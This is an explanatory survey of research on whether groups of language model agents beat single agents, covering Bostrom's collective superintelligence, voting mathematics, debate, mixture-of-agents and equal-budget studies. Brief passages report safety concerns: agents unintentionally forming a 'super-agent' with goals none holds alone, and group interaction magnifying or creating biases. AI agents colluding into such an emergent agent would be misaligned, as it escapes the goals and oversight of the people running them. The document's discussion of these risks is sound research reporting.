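# Do groups of language model agents outperform single agents? The evidence and its bearing on collective superintelligence

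## What the experiments are meant to test

A language model is an AI system that reads and writes text. Since about 2023, researchers have been testing whether a group of models, or of copies of one model, does better than a single model working alone. The members of a group work on the same problem, read one another's output and settle on an answer. The first studies reported clear gains. Most of those gains shrank or vanished when later studies gave the single model as much computing as the group, though groups of hundreds or thousands have since completed some very large jobs.

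In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machine intellects could come to far surpass human ones, and that such an intellect might consist of a great many lesser minds working together. Experiments with groups of language models offer an early chance to test whether lesser minds can combine into a more capable whole. How much the experiments can show depends on what the group is compared with.

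### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom reserves the word "superintelligence" for intellects far better than the best human minds at a wide range of general tasks, so a chess program does not qualify however well it plays. Chapter 3 of the book describes three forms. A speed superintelligence can do whatever a human intellect can do, but orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's example is a computer emulation of a human brain running at ten thousand times biological speed, which could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter", roughly as humans are smarter than chimpanzees or elephants. A collective superintelligence is "a system composed of a large number of smaller intellects" whose overall performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips" that of any cognitive system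 that exists today.

That last clause sets a very high bar, because Bostrom's cognitive systems include collective intelligences such as firms, academic communities, countries and even humankind as a whole. A collective superintelligence must far outperform all of them. He writes that neither a better format for academic conferences nor a 50% increase in the world's population would be enough. His example of what would be enough is MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If one person in every ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once.

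Some people doubt that adding minds produces discoveries at anything like that rate. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5* (2014), Katja Grace's notes on the chapter for an online reading group, one reader objected that the history of science was already a test of this. The reader estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, about as much as the number of scientists probably grew. Another commenter replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. The thread didn't settle the disagreement, but on either explanation the number of minds is a poor guide to what they will achieve.

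The three forms also suit different work. Speed helps most with long chains of sequential steps. A collective does best, in Bostrom's view, on problems that call for many different skills and on problems that break into parts its members can solve in parallel and check separately. Engineers can design separate components of a space shuttle at the same time, and the staff of one hamburger restaurant need not wait for the staff of another. Because each part needs little information from the rest, more workers can finish more parts, and a checker can find a mistake in one part without redoing the whole. Extra workers help much less when every part depends on the others. Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hacks could produce the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which one genius wrote alone. He suspects that some strategic thinking and some scientific breakthroughs are like this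 too.

Grace takes the comparison with speed further, arguing that a single mind with the same total speed should do at least as well as a collective at any task, because a collective needs a task it can divide and its members spend effort on communicating. Ten people looking for one fact on the internet find it only a bit sooner than one person would, whereas one person working ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time. Grace allows an exception because groups often contain people with different knowledge and approaches, though a single fast mind could also try different approaches in turn.

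Bostrom's MegaEarth is a loosely integrated collective of separate people who trade ideas. He suggests that if they kept improving how they communicate and work on hard problems together, they might eventually become one unified intellect. With enough integration, the collective superintelligence could become a quality superintelligence. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) addresses the related question of when it makes sense to view a group of agents as one agent. According to the paper, this matters for safety because several simple AI systems might, without anyone intending it, form a "super-agent" with goals and abilities that none of them has individually.

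### Beating a member and beating the world

Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence requires a group to outperform every existing mind and organisation across many domains. Most experiments with language models instead test whether a group outperforms one of its own members, and many of them don't even give the two equal resources.

Some of the confusion comes from vocabulary. *Superminds Test* (2026), a study of large societies of AI agents, says that a group has "collective intelligence" when its result surpasses what its best member produces alone. This definition, taken from research on human groups, is a sensible minimum, but a decent pub quiz team usually meets it without being a superintelligence. The definition also ignores resources, so a group can meet it just by using more than the member did.

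Researchers who write about superintelligence itself use a threshold close to Bostrom's. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes artificial superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, and lists large collectives of agents as one of four routes to it.

A group of agents can outperform a single agent without being a collective superintelligence, and the reverse is also possible. Five agents might beat one agent on school mathematics using the same computing power and still be worse at mathematics than a good university department. A million agents that together outperformed all of human science, engineering and business would be a collective superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, even if one enormous agent with the same computing power would have done better. The small experiments can provide evidence about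 whether adding agents improves ability, and on which kinds of problem.

### Agents, tokens and three baselines

In this field, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop on a task. It reads the task, writes out some reasoning, perhaps uses a tool such as a web search, reads the result and continues until it has an answer. Models read and write in tokens, units about the size of a word or part of a word. Every token takes computation, so researchers commonly measure effort by counting tokens. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents, at least one of which reads what another has written. Agents that never see one another's output are just separate agents, as *Superminds Test* also points out.

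Reading is what makes groups expensive. Suppose one agent writes 2,000 tokens to answer a question. Five agents write 10,000. If each then reads the other four answers and writes a revised one, the second round adds 8,000 tokens of reading and 2,000 of writing per agent, and the total comes to 60,000. The group has used thirty times as many tokens as the lone agent, after a single exchange. (Reading a token usually costs less than writing one, so the bill in money grows somewhat more slowly.)

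How to interpret a group's result depends on the single-agent baseline, the result from one agent that the experimenter compares with the group's. The weakest baseline is a single answer from one agent. If a group beats it, discussion may have helped, or the group may have done better only because it used thirty times as many tokens, so the experimenter can't tell from this comparison whether discussion made a difference.

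A majority vote is a better baseline. The experimenter asks one model the same question many times, keeps the attempts separate and takes the most common answer. Researchers call this self-consistency. It uses extra tokens without any communication between attempts, so a group that beats a vote using the same number of tokens has benefited from its members reading one another's answers.

The experimenter can instead give the group's whole budget to one agent and let it think longer, check its work and start again. By Grace's argument, this baseline should be hard to beat, since the single agent uses none of its budget on coordination and can always see all of its own work. An equal-budget comparison is a test in which both sides may use the same amount of a stated resource, such as tokens.

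### The arithmetic of voting

Voting can make a group more accurate than every one of its members without any of them learning anything. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved the basic result in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, his theorem concerns a majority vote between two options by voters who are competent and independent. Competent voters are right more often than wrong, and they are independent if one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely.

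If five voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right when at least three of them are. Exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or about 35%, where 10 is the number of ways to choose three voters out of five. Exactly four are right about 26% of the time, and all five about 8%. In total, the majority is right about 68% of the time, 8 percentage points more than any single voter. The advantage grows with more voters, as this table shows.

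| Number of voters | Independent, each right 60% of the time | Independent, each right 40% of the time | Each right 60% of the time, all making the same errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 60% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 60% |

The 40% column shows how the theorem applies in reverse. A vote amplifies whichever way the voters lean, so if they lean towards the wrong option, a bigger group is wrong more reliably. Adding two voters to an odd-sized group shows why one half is the dividing line. The newcomers can change the outcome only if the existing margin is a single vote. In that case the other votes cancel out, and if each voter's accuracy is p, the newcomers correct a wrong majority with probability (1 − p)p² and overturn a right one with probability p(1 − p)². The correction is more likely exactly when p is above one half.

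With more than two possible answers, the condition is looser, provided that the wrong answers are spread out. If a model gets a sum right 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% evenly over six wrong answers, the right answer will still win a large vote, because each wrong answer gets only about 10%.

### When the voters share their mistakes

The last column of the table assumes that all the voters give the same wrong answers to the same questions. Every vote is then unanimous, and the group is right exactly as often as one member. This is the case to worry about with language models, because a group often consists of copies of one model. The copies have had the same training, and their answers differ only because of a little randomness in how they pick words.

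Errors can overlap even if the copies never communicate. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on the easy half of a test and 30% of the time on the hard half, where a wrong option looks attractive. Its average accuracy is 60%, as in the table. But a majority vote over five separate attempts scores about 58%, and a very large vote scores 50% because it gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong. An experimenter therefore can't tell from average accuracy alone whether voting will help. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) also warns that correlated errors can reduce or even reverse the majority's advantage.

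Measurements suggest that agents' errors overlap heavily. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) tested 28 models on approving or rejecting factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite a common misconception. On a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones, repeated runs of the same model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and a vote of three runs gained almost nothing. Openly available models from different families had a correlation of about 0.6. In the simplest version of the paper's statistical model, voters have accuracy p (above one half) and correlation ρ, and as their number grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 60% accuracy and a correlation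 of 0.6, that limit is about 63%, compared with 100% for independent voters.

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), in which language models stood in for human voters, found the same rigidity. Claude, Anthropic's model, cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the people it represented. Both studies asked for simple choices. A model that writes out a long solution can diverge at more points, so its repeated attempts probably overlap less.

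Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of combining them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third expected by chance, and more accurate models shared more of their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the standard formula the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent voters. In the main test, the panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual error patterns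 would have scored about 94%.

A panel can even do worse than its best member, because weaker members outvote it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the vote missed a correct answer that some model had given.

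This qualifies one of Bostrom's own arguments. He lists easy copying among the advantages of digital minds, and imagines a "copy clan" of near-identical programs that share a goal and so avoid the quarrels of human organisations. The advantage holds for dividing up a job, since a thousand copies can each take a different part, but copies are bad at catching one another's mistakes.

The overlap in failures also determines whether compute is better used for more voters or for longer thinking. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares a vote over many samples with one agent that thinks as long as all of them together. Voting cannot remove failures that the samples share, and some errors remain however long a single agent thinks. With enough samples, the vote wins if its remaining failure rate is lower than the single agent's would be with unlimited thinking. In the paper's illustrative case,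 a single attempt fails 16% of the time, and unlimited thinking reduces that to 8%. If the samples either all fail together or fail independently, the vote can win in this case only when shared failures make up less than about half of a single attempt's failures.

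## The first studies, 2023 to 2024

Four well-known papers from 2023 and 2024 helped spread the idea that language models do better in groups. The models they used are long out of date, so their scores matter less now than what each paper compared the group with.

### A town of 25 agents

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) filled a simulated town with 25 agents running on GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Each agent played one resident, starting from a paragraph about that resident's job, family and acquaintances.

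At every step, a program writes what the agent perceives into a log, in plain English. The log soon grows too long for the model to read, so the program ranks the entries by the sum of three scores and shows the model only the top ones. Recency falls by 0.5% for each game hour since the program last retrieved the entry. Importance is the model's rating of the entry from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up). Relevance measures how close the entry's meaning is to the current situation.

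Two or three times a day, the model also reads the latest 100 entries, writes three questions about them and draws general conclusions, for example that a student is devoted to research. These "reflections" go into the log too. To plan, the model outlines the day in five to eight parts, then divides these into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, one agent would have eaten lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. As new observations arrive, the model either continues with the plan or reacts, perhaps by starting a conversation.

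The researchers gave one agent the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party and another the intention to run for mayor, then let the town run for two simulated days. By the end, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party and eight knew about the candidate. The researchers traced this knowledge to conversations in the log in every case. The number of pairs who knew each other rose from about 50 to 222, out of a possible 300. Five of the twelve agents invited to the party came. Of the seven who didn't, three said in interviews that they were busy, and four expressed interest but had made no plan to go.

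Park and colleagues measured believability by asking 100 people to rank interview answers from the full agents, from versions with parts of the memory removed, and from crowdworkers writing in character. The full agents came first and the agents with no memory came last, just below the crowdworkers. Each baseline was another way of producing one character's answers. The study never gave the town and a single agent the same problem, so it can't show whether a group solves more than an individual. It does show that 25 agents can pass on news and get some of the group to the same café at the same time.

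*SwarmWorld*, a paper by Pal, Wang and Buehler from August 2026, made the missing comparison between connected agents and agents searching alone. According to a summary by the research institute Envisioning, hundreds of initially identical agents built devices in a shared simulated world, learning mostly from what others had already built there. The experimenters then removed the agents and tested the devices against disturbances the agents had never seen. For the baseline, agents searched alone and the experimenters kept the best results. The connected society produced a broader and more resilient collection of devices, but isolated agents remained competitive at producing the single best one. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *SwarmWorld*, quotes the paper's description of this as "a bounded form of swarm advantage". The result is roughly what Bostrom's account of divisible work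 would predict, since many agents can extend a collection in parallel, while finding the single best device takes only one very good search.

*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes a study in *Science Advances* by Giordano De Marzo of the University of Konstanz and colleagues. The researchers gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless options. Then, one at a time, agents saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree, but most models tended to pick the more popular option, and small majorities could grow until the whole group agreed.

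One equation, borrowed from the physics of magnets, fitted all ten models. Only the "majority force", the strength of the pull towards the popular option, differed between models. The researchers used it to estimate how large a group could get before agreement became exponentially unlikely. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and around 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest size they tried.

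De Marzo told Öz that this is only "a basic ingredient" of cooperation. It is also a danger when a question does have a right answer, because agents that drift towards the majority no longer vote independently. Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can magnify individual models' biases, create new ones or even overturn the models' individual preferences. These effects changed with group size in ways that would not be apparent in a small group.

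### Debate

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested a group and a single agent on the same problems. In the group, several copies of a model first answer a question separately. Each copy then sees the others' answers and reasoning and is asked to update its own answer. This exchange repeats for a fixed number of rounds, and by the end the copies nearly always agree on one answer. Most experiments used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds.

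In one of the paper's examples, agents must find the total number of gems in a treasure chest. It holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent makes a mistake in its algebra and answers 225. The second correctly answers 595. After reading the second agent's solution, the first corrects the number of rubies to 140, but it wrongly subtracts 35 from the number of emeralds and gets 560. After one more exchange, it answers 595.

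The researchers compared debate with a single answer and with "reflection", in which one agent criticises and revises its own answer. On some tasks they also compared it with a majority vote. The table gives the percentage correct. Biographies are lists of facts about computer scientists, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

| Task | Single answer | Reflection | Majority vote | Debate |
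|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| School mathematics | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Biographies | 66.0 | 68.3 | not tested | 73.8 |
| MMLU | 63.9 | 57.7 | not tested | 71.1 |

Debate scored highest on every task and also improved the choice of chess moves. But the tests of arithmetic, school mathematics and MMLU had only 100 questions each. On school mathematics, debate beat the vote by four questions, about the standard error of either score. The 13-point lead on arithmetic is harder to attribute to chance.

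The vote also used less computation, since it counted only three answers, whereas three agents debating for two rounds write at least six and read one another's. Du and colleagues left voting out of the factual tests because individual responses are hard to compare. That is true of biographies, but they could easily have counted votes on multiple-choice questions.

The best evidence that the exchange itself helped comes from debates in which all the agents began with wrong answers and finished with the right one. A majority vote can't do that, because it only picks from answers already given. In a small trial with two different models, ChatGPT alone solved 14 of 20 school mathematics problems and Google's Bard alone solved 11, while the two in debate solved 17.

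Debates could also converge on a wrong answer, which the agents would then confidently affirm. Du and colleagues described the models as "agreeable", and found that telling them to hold more stubbornly to their own answers made debates longer and the final answers better. This fits the later finding about majority force. Debate helps when better arguments change agents' minds, but it may well do harm when agents give in because they are outnumbered.

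Debate did less well when other researchers tried it. In *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues tested debate only on GPT-3.5 and compared it with a plain vote over 40 answers. Debate again helped with school mathematics, scoring 83% against 73% for a single answer, but the vote scored 85%. On MMLU, debate scored 56%, the single answer 59% and the vote 70%. On programming problems, debate cut the score from 67% to 18%, apparently because mixing in other agents' code broke the program's logic. Using 40 answers gave the vote an unfair advantage, whereas Du and colleagues' comparison had favored debate. In later tests with equal budgets, much of debate's advantage disappeared.

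### Sampling and voting

Li and colleagues mainly studied voting. Their method, Agent Forest, takes a majority vote over up to 40 answers from one model. Programs rarely match word for word, so for programming problems the method picks the program whose text overlaps most with the others. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with one answer and with 40, averaged over ten runs. The competition problems come from MATH, a much harder set than the school problems.

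| Model | School mathematics, 1 → 40 | Competition mathematics, 1 → 40 | MMLU, 1 → 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 35 → 59 | 3 → 9 | 42 → 51 |
| Llama 2 70B | 54 → 74 | 5 → 11 | 55 → 60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 73 → 85 | 29 → 39 | 59 → 70 |

The finding that a small model could overtake a large one attracted attention. With a vote among 40 answers, Llama 2 13B scored 59% on school mathematics, while the 70B version scored 54% with a single answer. About 15 answers were enough to match the 70B model, so the other 25 added only around five points. Voting also raises the larger model's score, to 74%, but it uses more tokens. GPT-3.5 used about 235 tokens per attempt at a school problem, so 40 attempts would use roughly 9,400.

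Li and colleagues report that voting helps more on harder tasks, but this result depends on measuring the gain as a share of the starting score. By that measure, Llama 2 13B gained 200% on competition mathematics and 69% on the easier school mathematics. In percentage points, it gained 6 on competition mathematics and 24 on school mathematics. All three models gained more percentage points on school mathematics.

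The researchers used a made-up task to control difficulty more closely. GPT-3.5 had to multiply several pairs of random whole numbers, add up the products and say which of several equally likely intervals contained the total. The gain from voting rose as the numbers got bigger, peaked when they ranged up to 100 or 200 in size, and had dropped off by 400, probably because the right answer no longer came up often enough to win the vote. Longer sums gave larger gains, because errors accumulate from step to step. Accuracy fell when there were more intervals to choose from.

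That last result suggested splitting the problem into two stages. When the model first chose one of eight wide intervals for the total, then a narrower interval within it, accuracy rose from 21% to 31%. Using GPT-3.5 for the first stage and GPT-4 for the second gave 47%, compared with 35% for GPT-4 on the undivided problem.

The Agent Forest experiment measures the benefit of repeated sampling. Despite the paper's title, its "agents" are hardly a group, because none of them receives another's output.

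Later studies also found that voting helps. *Aviary* (2024) applied it to agents that use tools to answer multiple-choice questions in biology, and accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both question sets. On questions about the research literature, a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent with voting reached 89%, compared with a previous best reported score of 67%. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) retested Agent Forest with up to 25 samples and confirmed the gains in mathematics. However, extra votes did not close the gap in accuracy between ordinary questions and questions altered to trick the model, as would be expected if an altered question misleads most of the samples in the same way.

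### Layers of different models

Voting discards everything in the losing answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, instead had a model read all the answers and write a better one. Their system has three layers. In the first, six openly available models answer the question separately. In the second, each model reads all six answers, with a warning that some may be wrong, and writes an improved version. In the third, one model, Qwen1.5-110B, reads the six improved versions and writes the final answer. Each question therefore takes 13 model responses.

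The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 typical user requests. A judge based on GPT-4 compares each response with one written by an earlier version of GPT-4, and the score is the percentage of comparisons won, corrected for length. The mixture scored 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model. The best of the six members, WizardLM, scored 51.3% alone, and Qwen1.5-110B scored 43.9%.

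A group of weaker models had beaten the best model available, which was striking, but the score measures what another language model prefers. Although the judge's rankings correlate closely with human preferences (0.98), the result depends heavily on the details of the scoring. Without the correction for length, WizardLM alone scored 62.3%, above the mixture's 59.8%. On MT-Bench, another test with GPT-4 as the judge, the mixture beat GPT-4o by only 9.25 to 9.19 out of 10 and lost to GPT-4 Turbo, which got 9.31.

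Wang and colleagues also tested a cheaper version with two layers, which cost about as much as GPT-4o and scored higher, at 59.3%. To check whether mixing models mattered, they used Qwen1.5-110B to combine either one answer from each of the six models or six answers from a single model. The six-model version scored 61.3% and the single-model version 56.7%, and they concluded that diversity helps.

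*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) repeated this comparison and got the opposite result. It took six answers from WizardLM, the strongest model in the mixture, and had Qwen1.5-110B combine them. This "Self-MoA" scored 65.7%, while a two-layer mixture of all six models scored 59.1%. Self-MoA also slightly beat the original three-layer system, using seven responses instead of 13.

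They suspected that Wang and colleagues had sampled a weaker model in their single-model test, and a table in the original paper strongly suggests they were right. It lists scores for each model as the source of the answers. Qwen1.5-110B scores 56.7%, exactly the figure in the single-model test, while WizardLM scores 63.8%, higher than the mixture's 61.3%.

Li, Lin and colleagues explain this result as a trade-off between quality and diversity. Adding different models makes the answers more varied, but it usually means adding worse ones. They measured both properties in about 70 combinations of models and settings on each of three tests, and fitted a linear regression. An increase of one standard deviation in the answers' average accuracy was associated with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points in the final score, compared with 1.4 to 2.8 points for the same increase in diversity. Diversity therefore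 helps, but a drop in average accuracy can easily outweigh the benefit.

Mixing models scored higher in a few cases. On a blend of three tests, where each of three small models was best at one of them, the two best mixtures beat repeated samples from the best model overall by 0.17 and 0.35 points. Sampling the best model for each test again beat every mixture, but this requires knowing in advance which model suits which question. In another experiment, the researchers combined 30 answers from one model and then added a second model. The score rose by about two points when the second model was of similar ability and fell by more than one and a half when it was weaker.

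In Self-MoA, one copy of the model still reads what the others have written, so these results don't count against groups in general. But on tests with right and wrong answers, the gain over a single answer was modest. Combining six samples raised accuracy from 66.2% to 69.0% on MMLU and from 49.5% to 52.6% on CRUX, a test of reasoning about computer code.

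## Comparisons at equal budgets

### Voting before the debate starts

When five agents debate a question, each first answers it without seeing the others' work. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared a majority vote over those first answers with the result of the full debate. It tested two small open models on seven sets of questions, from arithmetic to medicine, giving 14 pairs of model and test.

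Averaged over the seven tests, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and two rounds of debate raised this to 71.5%. But a vote over the same agents' first answers scored 74.7%, so the group did better before debating than after. Longer debates scored lower than two rounds did.

| Model | One answer | Vote on first answers | Debate, 2 rounds | Debate, 3 rounds | Debate, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
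| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 71.1 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.9 | 67.6 |

A group can therefore beat a single answer even if its discussion contributes nothing, because the debate ends in a vote, and voting alone usually beats one answer.

The vote led by about three points overall, but debate beat it in six of the 14 pairs, always by less than three points. About half of the vote's lead comes from Qwen on arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and debate 76%. Without that pair, the lead falls to 1.6 points, and there is still no sign that debate helped overall. A larger Qwen model scored about 94% on school mathematics with either method. Debate did better on medical questions when the agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, scoring 84.2% against the vote's 82.4%.

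Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model in which an agent's belief works like an urn of colored balls. Suppose the urn holds six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so that the agent answers correctly 60% of the time. Each answer it reads from another agent adds one ball of the matching color. If the other agent is also right 60% of the time, the expected share of right balls afterwards is 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11, which is still 60%. A particular debate may move the agent towards the right answer or away from it, but the expected change is zero, a property that makes the process a martingale.

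The model assumes that agents count answers and ignore arguments. Good arguments are the main thing a debate is supposed to add, so the theorem can't prove them useless. The experiments provide better evidence against debate, because the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round. The final vote can still get worse, because discussion makes the agents' mistakes more alike.

Choi and colleagues also tried a debate in which any agent that reached the right answer had to keep it. Qwen's average rose to about 83%, well above the vote. This method requires knowing the answers in advance, but the result suggests that debate could work well with a reliable way to check answers, such as tests for a computer program. When they used the majority's answer in place of the correct one, debate scored about 76%, roughly the same as the vote.

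### Equal thinking

A single model can also spend a team's whole budget on thinking instead of voting. Tran and Kiela (2026) tested this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They counted only thinking tokens, the reasoning a model writes between reading a question and answering it, and set limits from 100 to 10,000 tokens. The models were Qwen3-30B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and a 70B model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The questions were multi-hop, so each answer depended on a chain of several facts.

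They compared the single agent with five kinds of team:

- **Sequential:** a planner splits the question into steps, and workers take them in turn.
- **Subtasks:** workers handle separate parts of the question at the same time.
- **Roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic all work on the full question.
- **Debate:** two agents answer and then criticise each other.
- **Ensemble:** several agents answer separately, and a judge picks one answer.

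The table gives the percentage correct, averaged over the four models and two question sets.

| Design | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Sequential | 36.4 | 37.9 | 38.7 |
| Subtasks | 32.2 | 36.9 | 39.9 |
| Roles | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.3 |
| Debate | 37.0 | 38.8 | 42.0 |
| Ensemble | 28.0 | 33.3 | 42.0 |

Most of the teams outscored the single agent at 100 tokens, but that is too few for any design to reason properly. From 500 tokens up, the single agent had the highest average. But with Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate scored higher than the single agent on the harder question set at every budget. Above 100 tokens, that lead was within the margin of error.

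The accounting, if anything, favored the teams, because it left out the tokens agents used to read one another's messages. The Gemini models also tended to stop thinking well before the limit, so a team, which makes several calls, did more thinking in total than a single agent. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on the harder questions, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent produced roughly 250 tokens of visible thinking and the sequential team produced about 500.

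The computer scientist Sanjeev Arora has objected that budgets of about 10,000 tokens are too small for teams to matter. The table gives this some support, since between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens the single agent gained less than a point and the ensemble nearly nine. But the teams only matched the single agent, and almost every design had stopped improving by 5,000 tokens, so a budget of a million tokens would probably change little on these questions. Testing Arora's objection properly would require tasks long enough to use the extra tokens.

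### Why a summary can't beat its source

Tran and Kiela also argue that the single agent should win in principle. The messages that agents in a team pass on (M) are made from what the single agent can already see in full (C). By a theorem called the data processing inequality, the messages therefore cannot contain more information about the right answer (Y) than C does. This is written I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C), where I measures how much one thing reveals about another.

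The same holds for decisions. Anyone with the full source could write the summary and then make the same decision as its reader, so the best decision based on the source is at least as good as the best decision based on the summary.

This is correct, but it compares ideal readers. A mathematics problem already contains all the information needed to determine its answer, but finding the answer still takes computation. The inequality doesn't show how best to organise a limited amount of computation. It also assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its input, while real models often miss information in long or messy texts.

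Tran and Kiela tested this second gap by damaging the text given to Qwen3. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still beat the sequential team. At 70%, the team was clearly better, perhaps because working in steps helped filter out the random tokens. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics didn't put the team ahead.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* argues that an ordinary long task can handicap a single agent in the same way as a text that is 70% gibberish, because the agent's context fills up with its own earlier work. In the paper's example, an agent checks a ledger, one transaction per step. With illustrative numbers, its chance of failing at a step rises from about 1% at the start to 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth. A fresh agent that takes over with a short summary starts again at the low rate but lacks whatever the summary left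 out.

The researchers measured both effects on a real ledger task and calculated that splitting the work among agents that each do five steps should start to outperform a single agent at a depth of about ten transactions. Splitting did better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with success rates within nine percentage points of the prediction. However, they tested only one model on one task, and none of their runs were short enough to check the crossover itself. A single agent could also clear its own context and continue from notes, with much the same benefit and drawback. The result therefore supports breaking up long work, but not necessarily among different agents.

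### Divisible and sequential tasks

Most questions in these studies need no tools. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that search, run programs and act over many steps. It compared a single agent with four team structures across six benchmarks and three model families, 260 configurations in total. In one structure, the agents worked independently and a program joined their outputs. The other three had a coordinator, open discussion among all the agents, or both.

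The study's preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), breaks the results down by task. Scores are percentages averaged over the models. The last column gives the change relative to the single agent for the worst and best team structures.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Change, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 | −35% to +9% |
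| Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2 | 51.1 | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 | −70% to −39% |

On average, the teams performed 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied so widely that this average is not very informative. The execution records help explain the extremes. In the financial task, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations, and a coordinator combined what they found. In the Minecraft task, which was to craft objects, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. This fits Bostrom's view that a collective does best on work that divides into parts.

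A single agent's score was the most reliable predictor of whether a team would help. In the preprint's regression, the estimated effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single agent's score in standard deviations from the mean. The effect is zero at P = 0.17, or a score of about 45%. Extra agents tend to help below that score and hurt above it. A stronger model would score above 45% on more tasks, so the case for using a team on any fixed set of tasks weakens as models improve.

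The threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of configurations on the software and command-line tasks. I wouldn't lean hard on the exact figure of 45%, however, 

because the 0.040 in the formula is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and those two tasks had only 20 problems per configuration. Kim and colleagues themselves call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". The command-line tasks show its limits, since the single agent scored well below 45% there and the best team still gained almost nothing.

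The budgets were also only loosely equal. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* matched the maximum number of reasoning rounds, but the teams' token budgets were 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's. The extra tokens may account for part of the teams' gain in finance, and they make the teams' losses in planning look worse.

### An audit, and a result that goes the other way

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, rechecked nine published studies to see how many of the teams' wins remained against a better baseline. In the five studies that compared teams with both a single answer and repeated sampling, teams beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those wins disappeared against repeated sampling. Only 15 of the 53 had been clearly larger than chance variation to begin with. Across all comparisons with repeated sampling or resource-matched baselines, teams trailed by an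 average of 4.2 percentage points, with a gap of 5.1 points against repeated sampling and 1.2 against resource-matched baselines.

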